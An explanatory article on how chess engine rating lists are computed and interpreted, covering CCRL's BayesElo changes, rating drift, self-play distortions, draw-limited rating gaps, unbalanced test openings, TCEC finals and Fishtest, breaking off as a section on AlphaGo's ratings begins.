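Vanthoor (2024), who had apparently missed the announcement, asked in *CCRL rating list* why many engines in the middle and lower parts of the Blitz list had dropped by about 120 points. Vanthoor had written one of them, Rustic, and now expected its current version to be rated around 2050 instead of 2170. Engines below 2400 had lost 100 points or more, those between 2900 and 3000 had lost little or nothing, and Stockfish seemed to have gained about 50. Shortly before, the same engines had risen by about 70 points when CCRL removed games played at old time controls. Their ratings had therefore changed substantially twice in quick succession, although the programs had not changed.

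Kaufman estimated from Vanthoor's figures that ratings had moved a little over 10% further from a point at or slightly above 3000. Rustic's expected rating roughly fits this estimate, since its distance below 3000 grew by 14%, from 830 to 950 points.

If the 14 engines from 2006 still set the list's level, the point where ratings stayed the same should be near those engines' average. But rebel13.nl's figures put the top of CCRL's list at only about 2920 in 2006, so their average must have been lower. CCRL may therefore have been setting its level in some other way by 2024. The evidence for this is weak, because Vanthoor looked at only a small sample of engines on the Blitz list.

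Kaufman welcomed the change because it brought the total spread closer to that of human Elo ratings. It also narrowed the gap between CCRL and CEGT on weak engines, which CEGT had rated much lower.

### One drawElo for every level

The new drawElo suits the database as a whole, but the database includes both beginners' programs and the strongest engines in the world. In the discussion before the change, a forum member, Michel, objected that BayesElo's predicted draw rate depends only on the rating gap between two engines. Under that assumption, two engines rated 1500 would draw as often as two rated 3600, but strong engines actually draw far more often, as Kaufman had pointed out in 2021.

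The effect on the ratings can be large. Suppose one weak engine beats another in 76% of their games and they never draw, while a strong engine scores the same 76% against another strong engine with 52 wins and 48 draws in every hundred games. Ordo would put both pairs 200 points apart. With drawElo at 194 and the scale factor of 0.74, BayesElo would put the weak engines about 250 points apart and the strong ones about 175. Kaufman expected ratings to remain too close together at the top and too far apart at the bottom after the recalculation.

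In CCRL's lists from September 2026, some rating gaps are still smaller than the plain Elo formula would give. On the list for a variant called Chess324, Stockfish 18 scored 63.4% against opponents rated 71.7 points lower on average, but the formula converts that score into a gap of 95 points. On the Fischer random list, its score of 57.6% converts to 53 points, compared with 45 in the ratings. The comparison is rough because an average hides how widely the opponents' ratings varied, and the pattern doesn't hold for every engine. PZChessBot's 67.3% on the Fischer random list converts to 125 points, while the gap in the ratings is 129.

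Kaufman thought the choice of drawElo depended on which engines people cared about. A value of 192 would probably suit ratings from about 2700 upwards, and 154 might suit a range starting at 2200. Michel suggested letting drawElo rise linearly with the opponents' average rating, which would mean estimating two numbers instead of one. Michel also thought BayesElo could not deal properly with heavily unbalanced openings that the engines replay with colours reversed.

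CCRL's testers did not regard Ordo as the correct standard either. Modern Times wrote in 2021 that one could just as well say that Ordo expands ratings as that BayesElo compresses them. An advantage of plain Elo is that a reader can convert a rating gap into an expected score without knowing how many games were drawn. With BayesElo, the reader also needs drawElo and the scale factor, which CCRL's rating tables do not include.

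### Stockfish 18 at 4093 and 3829

Stockfish 18's ratings of 4093 and 3829 come from CCRL's September 2026 lists for Fischer random chess and Chess324. In Fischer random chess, both sides start with their back-row pieces shuffled into the same order. Chess324 leaves the kings and rooks on their usual squares and shuffles the other pieces separately for each side, which gives 18 × 18 = 324 starting positions.

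Stockfish is rated 264 points lower on the Chess324 list than on the Fischer random list. Of the 16 engines that appear on both lists in the same version, 15 are rated between 264 and 286 points lower on the Chess324 list, and the other, Halogen 16, is rated 187 points lower. Nearly all of Stockfish's 264-point difference therefore comes from a difference in level between the two lists, which has no bearing on how well any of the engines plays either variant.

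The pools are also very different. According to CCRL, the Fischer random list had 808,907 games by 562 programs in February, all run by two people. One of them, Basti, had recently restarted the Chess324 list from scratch, and in September it had only 26 engines, all of them strong. Different engines topped the two lists. Reckless 0.9.0 led Stockfish 18 by 8 points in Fischer random chess, with a margin of error of 8 or 9 points on each rating, but trailed it by 7 points in Chess324, where the margins were 5 points.

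CCRL calculates its Blitz ratings for ordinary chess separately from those on its main list. Blitz games allow two minutes per game plus one second per move. On the May 2026 Blitz list, which used 1,961,809 games by 2,782 programs, the top entry was Stockfish 17.1, running on eight cores, at 3792. Stockfish was rated about 3650 on the main list. Banks warns in updates that a new engine's rating can fluctuate a lot early in testing, and strongly advises readers to consult other groups' lists as well.

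## Do the numbers drift once no human is in the pool?

Rating drift can mean any of three changes. The whole list may move up or down by the same amount, as CCRL's did when the group took 100 points off every engine. The gaps between engines may stretch or shrink, so that the same difference in strength appears as 60 points in one year and 40 in another. Or winning in the pool may come to depend on different abilities, so that an engine rated 3500 is a different kind of engine than before, even if the numbers on the list look steady.

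Testers can keep the whole level from shifting by fixing one engine's rating, but the gaps between engines can still change. On the 12-entry list *scct nn cs 3*, the tester fixed one version of the neural-network engine Lc0 at 3600. Stockfish came out at 3641 and the last engine, Orion 0.8, at 3105. If all the gaps stretched by 10%, Stockfish would rise by 4 points and Orion would fall by about 50. With Orion as the anchor, Stockfish would instead rise by 54 points, and the same stretching would look like inflation at the top of the list.

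Fixing the ratings of two engines, one at each end of the scale, would keep the gap between them constant, but the ratings might then no longer predict how the two would score against each other. An anchor engine plays as it always did, but no anchor can prevent changes in which abilities win games against the rest of the pool.

### How human lists inflate and deflate

FIDE adjusts existing ratings after new games. If both players have the same K, the winner gains exactly what the loser loses, so the sum of all ratings in a closed pool never changes, as *Convergence and stationary distribution of Elo rating systems* (2024) points out. In real federations, though, players join and leave. Suppose a junior joins at 1500, improves, and reaches 1900 by taking 400 points from other members. The others play as well as before but have 400 fewer points between them, and if the junior quits chess,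 those points leave the pool for good. A player who joins at 1500, sinks to 1200 and quits leaves 300 points behind, which pushes the other ratings up. *The self-justifying Elo rating system* (2018) gives the general rule that the average rating of active players inflates or deflates if the players who retire differ systematically from the average.

Unequal K factors also create and destroy points. If a newcomer with a K of 40 beats an equally rated veteran with a K of 10, the newcomer gains 20 points and the veteran loses 5, so the pool gains 15 points. If the newcomer loses, the pool loses 15 points.

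A player's own rating can also drift. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026) points out that this happens when the player's true expected score differs from the one the formula assigns. For example, a veteran who keeps meeting underrated juniors will lose points without playing any worse.

FIDE's ratings have recently suffered from deflation. In December 2023 its Council approved a set of remedies, most of them suggested by Jeff Sonas, and they took effect in March 2024 (Sonas 2024, *Compression and Calculation Improvements*). More than a year later, *FIDE Ratings Revisited* (2025) argued that ratings above 2000 were still deflating. It based this partly on active players' ratings in June 2015 and June 2025. But the number of active players surged between those dates, so the comparison cannot easily separate deflation from a change in who was playing.

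Engine lists avoid these problems if the testers calculate all the ratings together, without using earlier ratings. If a new engine has bad luck in its first match, later games correct its rating and, through it, the ratings of its opponents. A person who lost points to an underrated junior gets no such correction. Engine releases also don't improve with practice. Stockfish 11 plays as it did when it came out, provided the testers keep its settings and hardware the same. Its games stay in the calculation after the testers stop using it.

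The level of such a list can still move if the testers fix the average of the pool instead of the rating of one engine. Suppose the average is fixed at 3000 and the pool has three engines, rated 2900, 3000 and 3100. If an engine rated 3400 joins, the average rises to 3100, and the program has to subtract 100 points from every rating. The gaps between ratings can also change without any new games, as they did when CCRL changed its BayesElo settings in January 2024.

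### The dispute over the word "inflation"

In January 2026, De Billoëz noticed that Stockfish 17.1 had almost 3800 points on CCRL's Blitz list and about 3600 on its list for slower games, and concluded that at least one of the ratings had to be wrong. John Kominek disagreed, replying that the two lists were unconnected pools and that each accurately showed how its members performed against each other. Blitz ratings were higher, he said, because fast games are more sensitive to differences between engines. He accepted that human lists inflate and deflate, because federations update them game by game and have never found a wholly satisfactory way to add new players. But he wrote that the concept of inflation does not apply to ratings that a program fits to all the games at once.

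Stefan Pohl took the opposite view in the same thread, writing that computer ratings always inflate when somebody keeps a list, at slow time controls as well as fast ones. Pohl cited SSDF, which repeatedly had to lower the ratings on its list even though its computers had about three minutes per move.

Kominek is right about the mechanism, because nothing in a joint calculation adds points to the pool over time, and an anchor engine keeps the level fixed. But SSDF cut its ratings because they had risen above the human scale, and a joint calculation cannot prevent that if engines improve more against each other than against people. Pohl's "always" is harder to support, because there are hardly any results against people to check the newer lists against.

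Kominek did not deny that scales diverge, but he objected to the word "inflation", partly because it suggests a defect that testers should fix. He preferred "compression" and "dilation". He also noticed that human ratings look compressed beside engine ratings, because favourites in human chess score less than the formula predicts against much weaker opponents. He tentatively attributed this to people sometimes settling for a quick draw, for example to secure third prize in a last round, while engines play on.

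*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) tracks chess programs from 1957 to 2019 on a scale that joins two sets of ratings. Ratings up to 2006 come from games against people, and later ones come from the World Computer Chess Championship, where programs play each other. On this scale, a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more rating points. The paper also compares Stockfish's 3547 on CCRL's list with Carlsen's record of 2882 and puts the engine 665 points ahead. If Kaufman was right that rating gaps between engines should shrink to 70% of their size, the rise after 2006 is overstated by more than 40%, and part of the apparent progress comes from the change of scale. The paper's own check, which compares changes between observations instead of levels, gave only 93 points for a tenfold increase in computing power, with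 a wide margin of error.

### Kominek's experiment of 2023

On New Year's Day 2023, Kominek began an experiment that shows how badly a joint calculation of ratings can go wrong without any inflation. He gave each engine a fixed budget of nodes (the positions it could search before each move) instead of a clock, and doubled the budget at each step. At budgets up to 2^18 (262,144) nodes, all engines within about 1,000 rating points of each other played one another. The games started from the Chess324 positions, and he anchored the ratings by fixing an older engine, Gaviota 1.0, at its rating on CCRL's main list.

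Above 2^18 nodes, each version of Stockfish played only against itself at other node budgets. Kominek recalled three years later that Stockfish 15 with 2^22 nodes would play Stockfish 15 with budgets from 2^18 to 2^24. The largest budget was 2^29 nodes, about 537 million. Versions with that budget had the fewest opponents, and perhaps played just one match of 648 games, against the same version with half the budget.

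The calculation put Stockfish 10 and 11 above 4000 at the largest budgets, with no sign of levelling off, and Stockfish 10 somewhat ahead of 11. Versions 12 to 15.1 rose more slowly, converged, and levelled off at around 3600. This ranking reverses the versions' true order. Kominek considered it obvious that Stockfish 15.1 would crush Stockfish 10 at 2^29 nodes each. He reported no match between them at that budget, but he later played Stockfish 11 against Stockfish 10. Version 11 won 123 games, drew 475 and lost 50. It scored 55.6%, a lead of 39 points with a margin of error of about 14, so the ratings had put even these two closely related versions in the wrong order.

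The cause was a change in how Stockfish evaluates positions. Versions 10 and 11 used handwritten rules, while version 12 introduced a small neural network. Kominek found that the versions with a network could always draw a certain share of the Chess324 games, which limits the rating gap between two players however strong the better one is. The older versions had no such guaranteed draws, and a copy with a bigger node budget kept finding mistakes to exploit. Even at the top of the range, Stockfish 11 with 2^29 nodes beat itself with 2^28 nodes by 122 wins to 39, with 487 draws, which is a lead of 45 points. Over the eleven doublings between 2^18 and 2^29, steps of that size add up to nearly 500 points. Each step correctly measured how well Stockfish 11 could beat a copy with half the nodes, but the total was a poor guide to how it would do against Stockfish 15.

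Error bars don't reveal a fault like this, because they measure how much the ratings would vary if somebody replayed the same matches, assuming the games are independent samples of the same kind of contest. A match of 648 games like the ones above has a margin of about 13 points, and a chain of eleven such matches has a margin of about 43. The two families of Stockfish ended up some 400 points apart in the wrong order. Replaying every match would have produced almost the same ratings, and playing ten times as many games would have narrowed the error bars around those wrong ratings.

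Kominek concluded that testers should play as many matches as possible between different versions, both stronger and weaker. His later data included such matches, and in it Stockfish 11 at 2^29 nodes was rated 3809 after 6,480 games. If he kept the same anchor, the new games lowered its rating by about 200 points or more.

Even with cross-links, the ratings did not fit every pairing. Stockfish 11 led Stockfish 10 by 27.5 points in the new ratings, compared with 39 in their direct match. Its lead over a copy of itself with half the budget was 15 points instead of 45. Kominek described such a list as a compromise between older versions that stretch the scale and newer ones that compress it.

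Published lists are much better linked than the upper half of this experiment because different engines play each other all the time. But CCRL's testers try to avoid pairing engines that are about 400 or more points apart. The rating gap between an engine at 2000 and one at 3600 therefore depends almost entirely on chains of at least four pairings, and a small distortion in each would add up in the same way.

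### Matches between versions of one program

Programmers were playing their programs against themselves long before Stockfish. In 1982 Ken Thompson tested the chess machine Belle against copies that searched one ply (a move by one side) less deeply. Heinz (2000), in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, reports that each extra ply gained an average of 246 rating points, and 217 in a second test in 1983. Heinz considered all such early tests too small to measure the gain reliably, since Thompson's matches lasted only 20 games each.

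A test in which a program plays only itself cannot show whether it would gain as much against other opponents. Hans Berliner and colleagues published an experiment in 1990 that allows this comparison. It used the chess machine Hitech and Lotech, a simplified variant without knowledge of king safety and some other subjects. Each program played at six depths, from 4 to 9 plies, with 16 games for every pairing. Robert Hyatt copied the results into a forum thread, Arsenault's *Suggested chess experiment* (1999).

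Lotech at 7, 8 and 9 plies scored 14 out of 16 each time against itself at one ply less, a gap of 338 rating points. Against Hitech at 6 plies, the same three extra plies raised Lotech's score from 4 to 5.5, then 7, then 9.5, gains of only about 80, 70 and 110 rating points.

Other opponents in the table show a smaller contrast. If each ply is worth the same number of Elo points, the best fit to all the games among Lotech's 6- to 9-ply versions is about 280 points per ply, while the best fit to all their games against Hitech is about 130. For Hitech, the figures are about 215 among its own versions and 170 against Lotech. With so few games, Hitech's difference could be chance, but Lotech's is less likely to be.

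Tests that doubled the computing speed or time, instead of adding a ply, also suggest that gains are larger in self-play than against other programs. In Heinz's survey, the program TechMate gained 156 points per doubling against itself, and Zugzwang gained 109. SSDF estimated a gain of about 70 points per doubling from a list on which different programs played each other. The programs and machines differed, though, so the comparison is only suggestive.

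A likely reason is that two versions of a program share most of their knowledge and most of their weaknesses. The version that searches deeper finds everything its opponent finds and a little more, so it can exploit the opponent's mistakes while the opponent fails to exploit its remaining weaknesses. Another program may play into positions that both versions evaluate poorly, where searching an extra ply helps less.

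Tomic used distances to illustrate a similar explanation for the stretched gaps on SSDF's list. A program that takes two steps of improvement in the same direction, such as speed, ends up two units from its starting point. If each step can go in either of two directions, the possible combinations average 1.80 units from the start, and with three directions they average 1.71. People differ in more ways than programs do, so by this analogy the same amount of improvement would separate them less. Tomic offered this only as an illustration, and it does not provide a factor for converting ratings.

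Self-play can also understate a gain. In *Issue with self play testing*, CRoberson describes teaching the engine Ares to make a certain kind of attack on the king and to defend against it. The new version beat the old one by 28 points. But the old version never made such attacks, so the games did not test the new version's defence. The programmer thought the true gain might be twice as large.

Rating an engine mostly against similar engines may also reward the wrong things. Peter Berger reported in De Billoëz's thread that Crafty, a far weaker engine, practically always gets at least one draw in about ten slow games against the latest Stockfish or Lc0 from the normal starting position. One draw in ten games limits the measured gap to about 510 points. Berger believed that the top engines would win these games if their developers tested them more often against weaker opponents. Kominek's simpler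 explanation was that the normal starting position leads to many draws. It had the third-highest draw rate of all 324 positions in his data. Neither had trained or tuned an engine against weaker opponents to see whether Crafty still draws, which would decide between the two explanations.

### Why gaps shrink when engines have more time

Heinz's own experiment was much larger than earlier ones. The commercial program Fritz 6 played 14,650 games against itself in seven matches, with one side always searching one ply deeper. The last column below shows the gap calculated without draws.

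| Search depths in plies | Draws | Rating gap | Gap without draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 against 5 | 30.5% | 159 | 250 |
| 7 against 6 | 35.5% | 169 | 301 |
| 8 against 7 | 40.4% | 137 | 257 |
| 9 against 8 | 45.3% | 118 | 240 |
| 10 against 9 | 48.5% | 112 | 243 |
| 11 against 10 | 51.3% | 101 | 231 |
| 12 against 11 | 52.4% | 84 | 191 |

An extra ply was worth about half as much at the bottom of the table as at the top. The deeper searcher lost around 11% of its games throughout, but it won less and drew more as both engines searched deeper. This is because an opponent that searches 11 plies makes fewer mistakes than one that searches 5. Engines search deeper when they have more time, so longer time controls should shrink rating gaps in the same way.

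In the forum thread *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, Muller and Hair attributed much of the shrinkage to draws. Hair had measured the gain from doubling the node budget of the engine Gaviota and found that it fell much less if he ignored drawn games. Heinz's results show the same pattern, with the rating gap falling by 47% from the first match to the last, but by only 24% when draws are excluded. Hair called the decline an artifact, but whether it is one depends on what the rating is for. A gap of 84 points correctly predicts that the deeper searcher will score 62%, and is misleading only if someone takes it to mean that the twelfth ply improved the moves half as much as the sixth did.

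The gaps also shrink in very fast games. When Kominek compared later versions of Stockfish with version 10 at equal node budgets, the lead of version 12 and its successors was largest between 2^14 and 2^18 nodes per move. With smaller budgets, both sides make many mistakes but are too weak to exploit them fully, and with larger budgets they make fewer mistakes. Kominek estimated that the powerful computers used for the top engine events search about 2^31 nodes per move in blitz and 2^37 in classical games, both far beyond the peak.

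Rating gaps do not always shrink, though. In *Nunemaker Chess Rating List (NCRL)*, a tester posting as can00336 rated a set of engines separately at several time controls, each twice as long as the one before. Kaufman noticed that draws became more common with every doubling, but the rating gap between the top and bottom engines hardly changed. He suggested that the stronger engines made better use of the extra time, which would offset the effect of the draws. The tester had only one quad-core computer, and others in the thread thought the project needed many more games.

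Engines have also gained less from extra time as they have improved. *the new chess world champion* (2014) reports that estimates of the gain from each doubling of speed had fallen from 50 points to about 30 over the previous ten years. By March 2026, Blass, in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo* (2026), thought that the best engines gained almost nothing from extra time. This is a forum member's estimate, but it fits Kominek's experiment, in which the later Stockfish versions levelled off.

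Differences in thinking time can also explain the two ratings that puzzled De Billoëz. Suppose an engine is rated 3000 on both CCRL's Blitz list and its slower list, and that rating gaps are a third wider in blitz. An engine rated 3600 on the slower list would then be rated 3800 in blitz, and both ratings would correctly predict its results within their own pools. If the testers joined the pools by having engines with blitz time play engines with the slower list's time, the order of the two Stockfish ratings would almost certainly reverse, because the same program plays at least as well with more time. Kominek had suggested linking the lists this way, but he wrote that CCRL's testers had so far shown no interest.

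## How are engines told apart when most games are drawn?

Two engines that draw every game against each other get the same Elo rating, even if one plays better chess. The best engines draw almost every game when they start from the normal position and have plenty of time. To find differences that ordinary games no longer show, testers have changed both the starting positions and the way they count results.

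### How draws cap a rating gap

Suppose a weaker engine always manages to draw a share f of its games, however strong its opponent is. At best, the opponent wins all the others and scores 1 − f/2, which leaves f/2 for the weaker engine. The Elo formula turns these scores into the largest possible gap:

maximum gap = 400 × log10((2 − f) / f)

| Share of games always drawn | Opponent's best score | Maximum gap |
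|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 512 |
| 50% | 75% | 191 |
| 75% | 62.5% | 89 |
| 90% | 55% | 35 |
| 99% | 50.5% | 3.5 |

Schröder's recent *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List* reports 27,000 games between Stockfish 18 and nine other engines, 62.1% of them drawn. Stockfish 15, which is almost four years older, won 142 games against Stockfish 18, drew 1,942 and lost 916, which puts it 92 points behind. If Stockfish 15 could hold those draws against any opponent, even an engine that won all the other games would finish only 128 points ahead of it. A stronger engine could probably have won some of the drawn games, so the true cap on the lead is likely to be higher.

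### Openings that favour one side

One remedy is to start from positions in which a draw is less likely, which testers can find with the help of engine evaluations. Stockfish's developers scale its evaluation so that +1.0 means a 50% chance of winning, while 0.0 means that a draw is almost certain. Near +1.0, slightly better play can decide whether the game is won or drawn. If the advantage is much larger, the favoured side wins whichever engine plays it.

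Since these openings are unfair, each engine plays them once with each colour, and testers score the two games together as a game pair. Contributors to the Lichess forum thread *ELO rating* reasoned that two draws suggest the opening position is a draw, while one win each suggests it is a win for the favoured side. A score of 1.5–0.5 proves that an engine made a mistake, because either the position was a draw and the loser went wrong, or it was a win and one engine failed to win it. One contributor thought that even openings evaluated at +0.80 would lead almost exclusively to pairs of draws.

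Pohl has built large sets of such openings, called UHO, for "unbalanced human openings". One of Pohl's test series uses 500 opening lines with evaluations between +1.20 and +1.29. Each run consists of 15,000 games at three minutes plus one second per move and takes about three and a half days. In *SPCC*, Pohl describes the resulting rating list as the first to use UHO and to publish game-pair statistics.

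An evaluation is only a rough guide to how well an opening separates engines. In De Billoëz's thread, Kominek described a comparison of all 324 starting positions of Chess324. For each position, he calculated the gap between the ten highest-rated engines in his data and twelve others rated about 160 points lower. The gaps ranged from about 80 to 240 points. The normal starting position was the third worst at separating the groups. The second-best position had an evaluation of −0.04, which is almost level, yet it produced a gap of 232 points, with 52.5% draws.

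Kominek suggested that Stockfish's developers play many games and then keep the openings that best separated two versions. They would need to check the chosen openings with new games, because the best of 324 measurements is probably ahead partly by luck.

### The championship finals

The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) has run online since 2010, and many people regard it as the unofficial world championship for engines. The top two engines in its Premier Division play a 100-game final, in which each engine plays 50 openings with both colours. Each side has two hours plus 12 seconds per move. Jeroen Noomen chose the openings for the Season 27 final. A typical game in that final lasted nearly four and a half hours, according to *Season 27 superfinal statistics* (2025). Only 19% of the games ended in checkmate. TCEC's own draw rule ended 44%, and endgame tablebases settled 34%.

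Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* lists the results of every final Stockfish has won.

| Season | Opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses | Stockfish's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (2016) | Houdini | 17 | 75 | 8 | 54.5 |
| 11 (2018) | Houdini | 20 | 78 | 2 | 59 |
| 14 (2018–19) | Lc0 | 10 | 81 | 9 | 50.5 |
| 20 (2020–21) | Lc0 | 14 | 78 | 8 | 53 |
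| 22 (2022) | Komodo Dragon | 28 | 63 | 9 | 59.5 |
| 25 (2023) | Lc0 | 27 | 50 | 23 | 52 |
| 27 (2024–25) | Lc0 | 35 | 47 | 18 | 58.5 |
| 28 (2025) | Lc0 | 36 | 43 | 21 | 57.5 |
| 29 (2026) | Reckless | 41 | 36 | 23 | 59 |

Stockfish beat Houdini 59–41 in 2018 and Reckless by the same score in 2026, but the 2026 match had fewer than half as many draws. Stockfish lost 2 games to Houdini and 23 to Reckless. Chessdom noted after Season 28 that Stockfish was still getting clearly stronger every season and that TCEC had acquired much more powerful hardware. Both changes should produce more draws, so the openings almost certainly explain the drop.

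The final of Season 28 shows why testers count pairs. *Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025) describes a French Defence opening that White won both times, so the pair ended 1–1. In another pair, from the Old Benoni, the first game was a draw and Stockfish won the second, so it won the pair. The account of the whole match implies these totals.

| Stockfish's points from the pair | Number of pairs |
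|---|---|
| 2 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 18 |
| 1 | 26 |
| 0.5 | 5 |
| 0 | 0 |

Stockfish won both games of one pair only because Lc0 ran out of time in a drawn position, probably through a bug.

Counted game by game, Stockfish's 57.5% score gives it a lead of 52 points with a margin of error of about 52, so the result is barely distinguishable from an even match. This calculation treats every win and loss as independent. But 16 of the 26 tied pairs must have consisted of one win for each engine, and most of those wins were due to the opening. Calculating from the pairs instead reduces the margin of error for the same games to about 33 points.

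Testers can also count each pair of games as one result. Stockfish then has 19 wins, 26 draws and 5 losses, a score of 64% and a lead of 100 points. Kominek pointed out that counting pairs raises the cap on rating gaps. If a weaker engine always draws with the favoured side and loses with the other, it draws half its games, and the gap cannot exceed 191 points. But its opponent wins every pair, so the gap measured in pairs has no cap. These larger gaps predict shares of pairs rather than shares of points, so they are not comparable with ordinary Elo gaps.

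Chess.com runs a rival event, the Computer Chess Championship, with much faster games. Stockfish has won all of the championship's main events since late 2020. TCEC also holds a knockout cup. Stockfish beat Lc0 in the November 2026 final with five wins, four losses and 15 draws, but a one-win lead over 24 games is very weak evidence that Stockfish was the stronger engine.

### Fishtest

Stockfish's developers need to detect much smaller differences than a championship final can show, because a single change to the program may raise its rating by only a point or two. They use Fishtest, a system in which volunteers' computers play a changed version of Stockfish against a reference version. By November 2026, Fishtest had played more than 10 billion games.

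A gain of two Elo points raises the expected score from 50% to about 50.29%. If 90% of the games are draws and the two versions share the rest almost equally, the result of one game has a standard deviation of about 0.158 points. The average of n games has a standard error of 0.158/√n, so the gain is two standard errors above zero when

n = (2 × 0.158 / 0.00288)² ≈ 12,000

Even then, a developer who required a measured gain of at least two standard errors would reject a real two-point gain about half the time, because the measured gain is as likely to fall below the true value as above it.

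With 50% draws, detecting the same two-point gain would take about 60,000 games. More draws make testing easier in this calculation because they reduce the noise while the gain stays fixed at two points. In practice, more draws usually shrink the gain as well. Suppose a new version wins three games for every two it loses. With 50% draws, it leads by 35 points, and about 200 games are enough to put that lead two standard errors above zero. With 90% draws, it leads by only 7 points, and the developers need about 1,000 games to reach the same threshold.

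Fishtest deals with this by using normalised Elo, which divides the score advantage by the noise:

normalised Elo = 347 × (score − 0.5) / standard deviation of one game

The factor of 347 makes normalised Elo equal to ordinary Elo for closely matched engines that never draw. A gain of two ordinary Elo points equals 2.8 normalised points when 50% of games are drawn, and 6.3 when 90% are. Two changes with the same normalised gain take the same number of games to detect, whatever the draw rate. When Fishtest calculates the standard deviation from game pairs, unfair openings no longer inflate it.

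Fishtest uses the results so far to decide when to stop testing a change, instead of fixing the number of games in advance. Its method, the sequential probability ratio test, compares two hypotheses, for instance that the change gains nothing and that it gains two points. As games finish, Fishtest calculates how much more probable the results are under one hypothesis than under the other. If the developers accept a 5% risk of error in each direction, the test stops once this ratio reaches about 19. Tests of very good and very bad changes therefore finish quickly, while a change worth one point, halfway between the hypotheses, takes longest to test.

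Testing for small gains takes many games. Michel noted in *SPRT and narrowing of (elo1 - elo0) difference* that the expected length of a test is inversely proportional to the square of the distance between its two hypotheses. In an example from the same discussion, with about 60% draws, a test whose hypotheses are six BayesElo points apart needs an average of about 28,000 games in the worst case. If they are two points apart, it needs about nine times as many, or about 255,000.

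Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* describes two refinements. Fishtest estimates the chances of each result from the games as they are played, because nobody knows the exact chances beforehand. It also records which of the five possible scores each pair of games produced, instead of counting wins, draws and losses, so a test needs substantially fewer games. Comparing the two counts also gives an estimate of how lopsided the openings are. Fishtest separately checks for volunteers' computers whose results differ suspiciously from everyone else's.

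Stockfish's developers report both Elo gains and game-pair results when they release a new version. Stockfish 18 gained up to 46 Elo points on Stockfish 17 and won four times as many game pairs as it lost. Stockfish 19 gained up to 44 points on Stockfish 18 and won more than three times as many pairs as it lost. These results come from games between Stockfish versions, so the gains against other engines may differ.

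Independent lists show smaller gains for Stockfish 18. The Computer Chess Index (2026) rates each version at three time controls, and SCCT (2026), a hobby list, tested several versions with "strong openings".

| Source | Stockfish 18's lead over Stockfish 17 |
|---|---|
| Stockfish's announcement | up to 46 |
| Computer Chess Index, short games | 31 |
| Computer Chess Index, long games | 10 |
| Computer Chess Index, very long games | 27 |
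| SCCT | 3 |

In SCCT's test, Stockfish 18 drew 73% of its games, and each version's rating had a margin of error of 5 points. Its 3-point lead could therefore reflect no improvement or a modest one, but hardly one of 46 points under those conditions. The lists used different opponents, openings and time controls, so the table cannot show how much of the disagreement comes from draws.

### Is it still the same game?

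An engine might become better at attacking and defending unbalanced positions without becoming harder to beat from the normal start. If so, a rating list based on unbalanced openings would show progress that makes no difference to chess as people usually play it.

Correspondence chess partly supports this objection. Its players may consult engines and have days for each move. According to contributors to the *ELO rating* thread, the correspondence world championship that started in 2022 had produced 126 draws and no decisive games. A qualifying event from 2024 had 136 draws and one decisive game, in which the loser made a large blunder by playing a move outside the engine's top five suggestions. At this level, a better engine has almost no chance of winning from the normal starting position.

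The choice of openings can also affect which engine looks stronger. In the 2020 TCEC final between Stockfish and Lc0, the score was still level at game 51. The openings then became more unbalanced, and Stockfish won the match 54.5–45.5 because it was better at converting superior positions into wins. With balanced openings throughout, the match might have been very close.

Defenders of unbalanced openings reply that balanced ones hide real differences between engines. One contributor to the thread called the top of CCRL's list "basically a coin toss" for this reason. An unbalanced opening still leads to ordinary chess positions, which take the same calculation and judgement to play. People also use engines to analyse games in which one side is already worse, and there it matters whether the engine can tell a difficult draw from a loss.

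It makes sense to use unbalanced openings when developing an engine, since a draw from the normal start may hide an improvement that would matter in other positions. But this doesn't justify using the resulting ratings to predict games from the normal start. Predicting those games requires results from balanced openings, even if they show only that the next game will probably be a draw.

### Is there a highest possible rating?

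Regan used the draw cap to argue that chess ratings have a ceiling. Suppose an engine could draw a certain share of its games against any strategy, including perfect play. No opponent could then earn a rating from playing it that exceeded the engine's own by more than the maximum gap for that share of draws. The engine might have to vary its moves at random, even choosing slightly inferior ones, so that opponents couldn't prepare for a predictable weakness.

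Regan did not estimate d. With Stockfish at 3650 on CCRL's list, different assumptions give very different ceilings.

| Share of games Stockfish could always draw | Highest possible rating |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 4160 |
| 50% | about 3840 |
| 90% | about 3685 |

These are ceilings for games played under CCRL's conditions. On Pohl's scale, where Stockfish 19 is rated 3905, the same assumptions give ceilings between about 3940 and 4415. Regan thought the ceiling might be near in chess but higher in Go, where each player makes more than a hundred moves and a tiny difference separates a win from a loss.

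The 126 correspondence draws suggest a large d, at least when players have days to think. If each game had a 2.4% chance of a decisive result, a run of 126 draws would occur only about 5% of the time. Even if one side won all of those decisive games, it would lead by only about 8 rating points. But the draws do not prove perfect play, because both sides may have made mistakes that their opponents could not exploit but a perfect player could have.

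The rating gains between Stockfish versions also shrink as thinking time grows. From version 12 to version 18, Stockfish's rating on the Computer Chess Index rose by 227 points in short games, 139 in long ones and 135 in very long ones. When Kominek gave later versions more time, their ratings levelled off near 3600. This pattern could arise because engines are approaching a limit to skill, or because the rating scale depends on results that extra skill no longer changes much. Stockfish 19's pair results against version 18 favour the second explanation, because they show that version 18 still made mistakes that could be exploited.

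Perfect play in one phase of the game may add very little to a rating. A contributor to the *ELO rating* thread said seven-piece tablebases add less than 5 Elo points to Stockfish's rating, even with unbalanced openings. Another expected eight-piece tables to make a huge difference, because eight pieces can be divided equally between the players, but had no test results to support this.

Even a perfect player would have no single rating. If chess is a draw with best play, as nearly everyone believes, a player could choose at random among the moves that keep the draw and never lose from the normal start. Such a player would do little to set problems for weaker opponents and might draw many games that Stockfish would win. Stockfish missed the 2017 TCEC final for a similar reason. It lost no games in the stage before the final but finished third because it drew too often with lower-rated engines.

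## How were AlphaGo and its successors rated?

Go games almost never end in draws, because White usually gets a fractional number of points, called komi, as compensation for moving second. Draws therefore don't limit the rating gap between two Go programs the way they do in chess. DeepMind's published ratings for AlphaGo rose from 3140 in 2016 to 5185 in 2017, when the best human player was rated below 3700. Very few of the games used to calculate these ratings involved human players.

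### Ten games against Fan Hui

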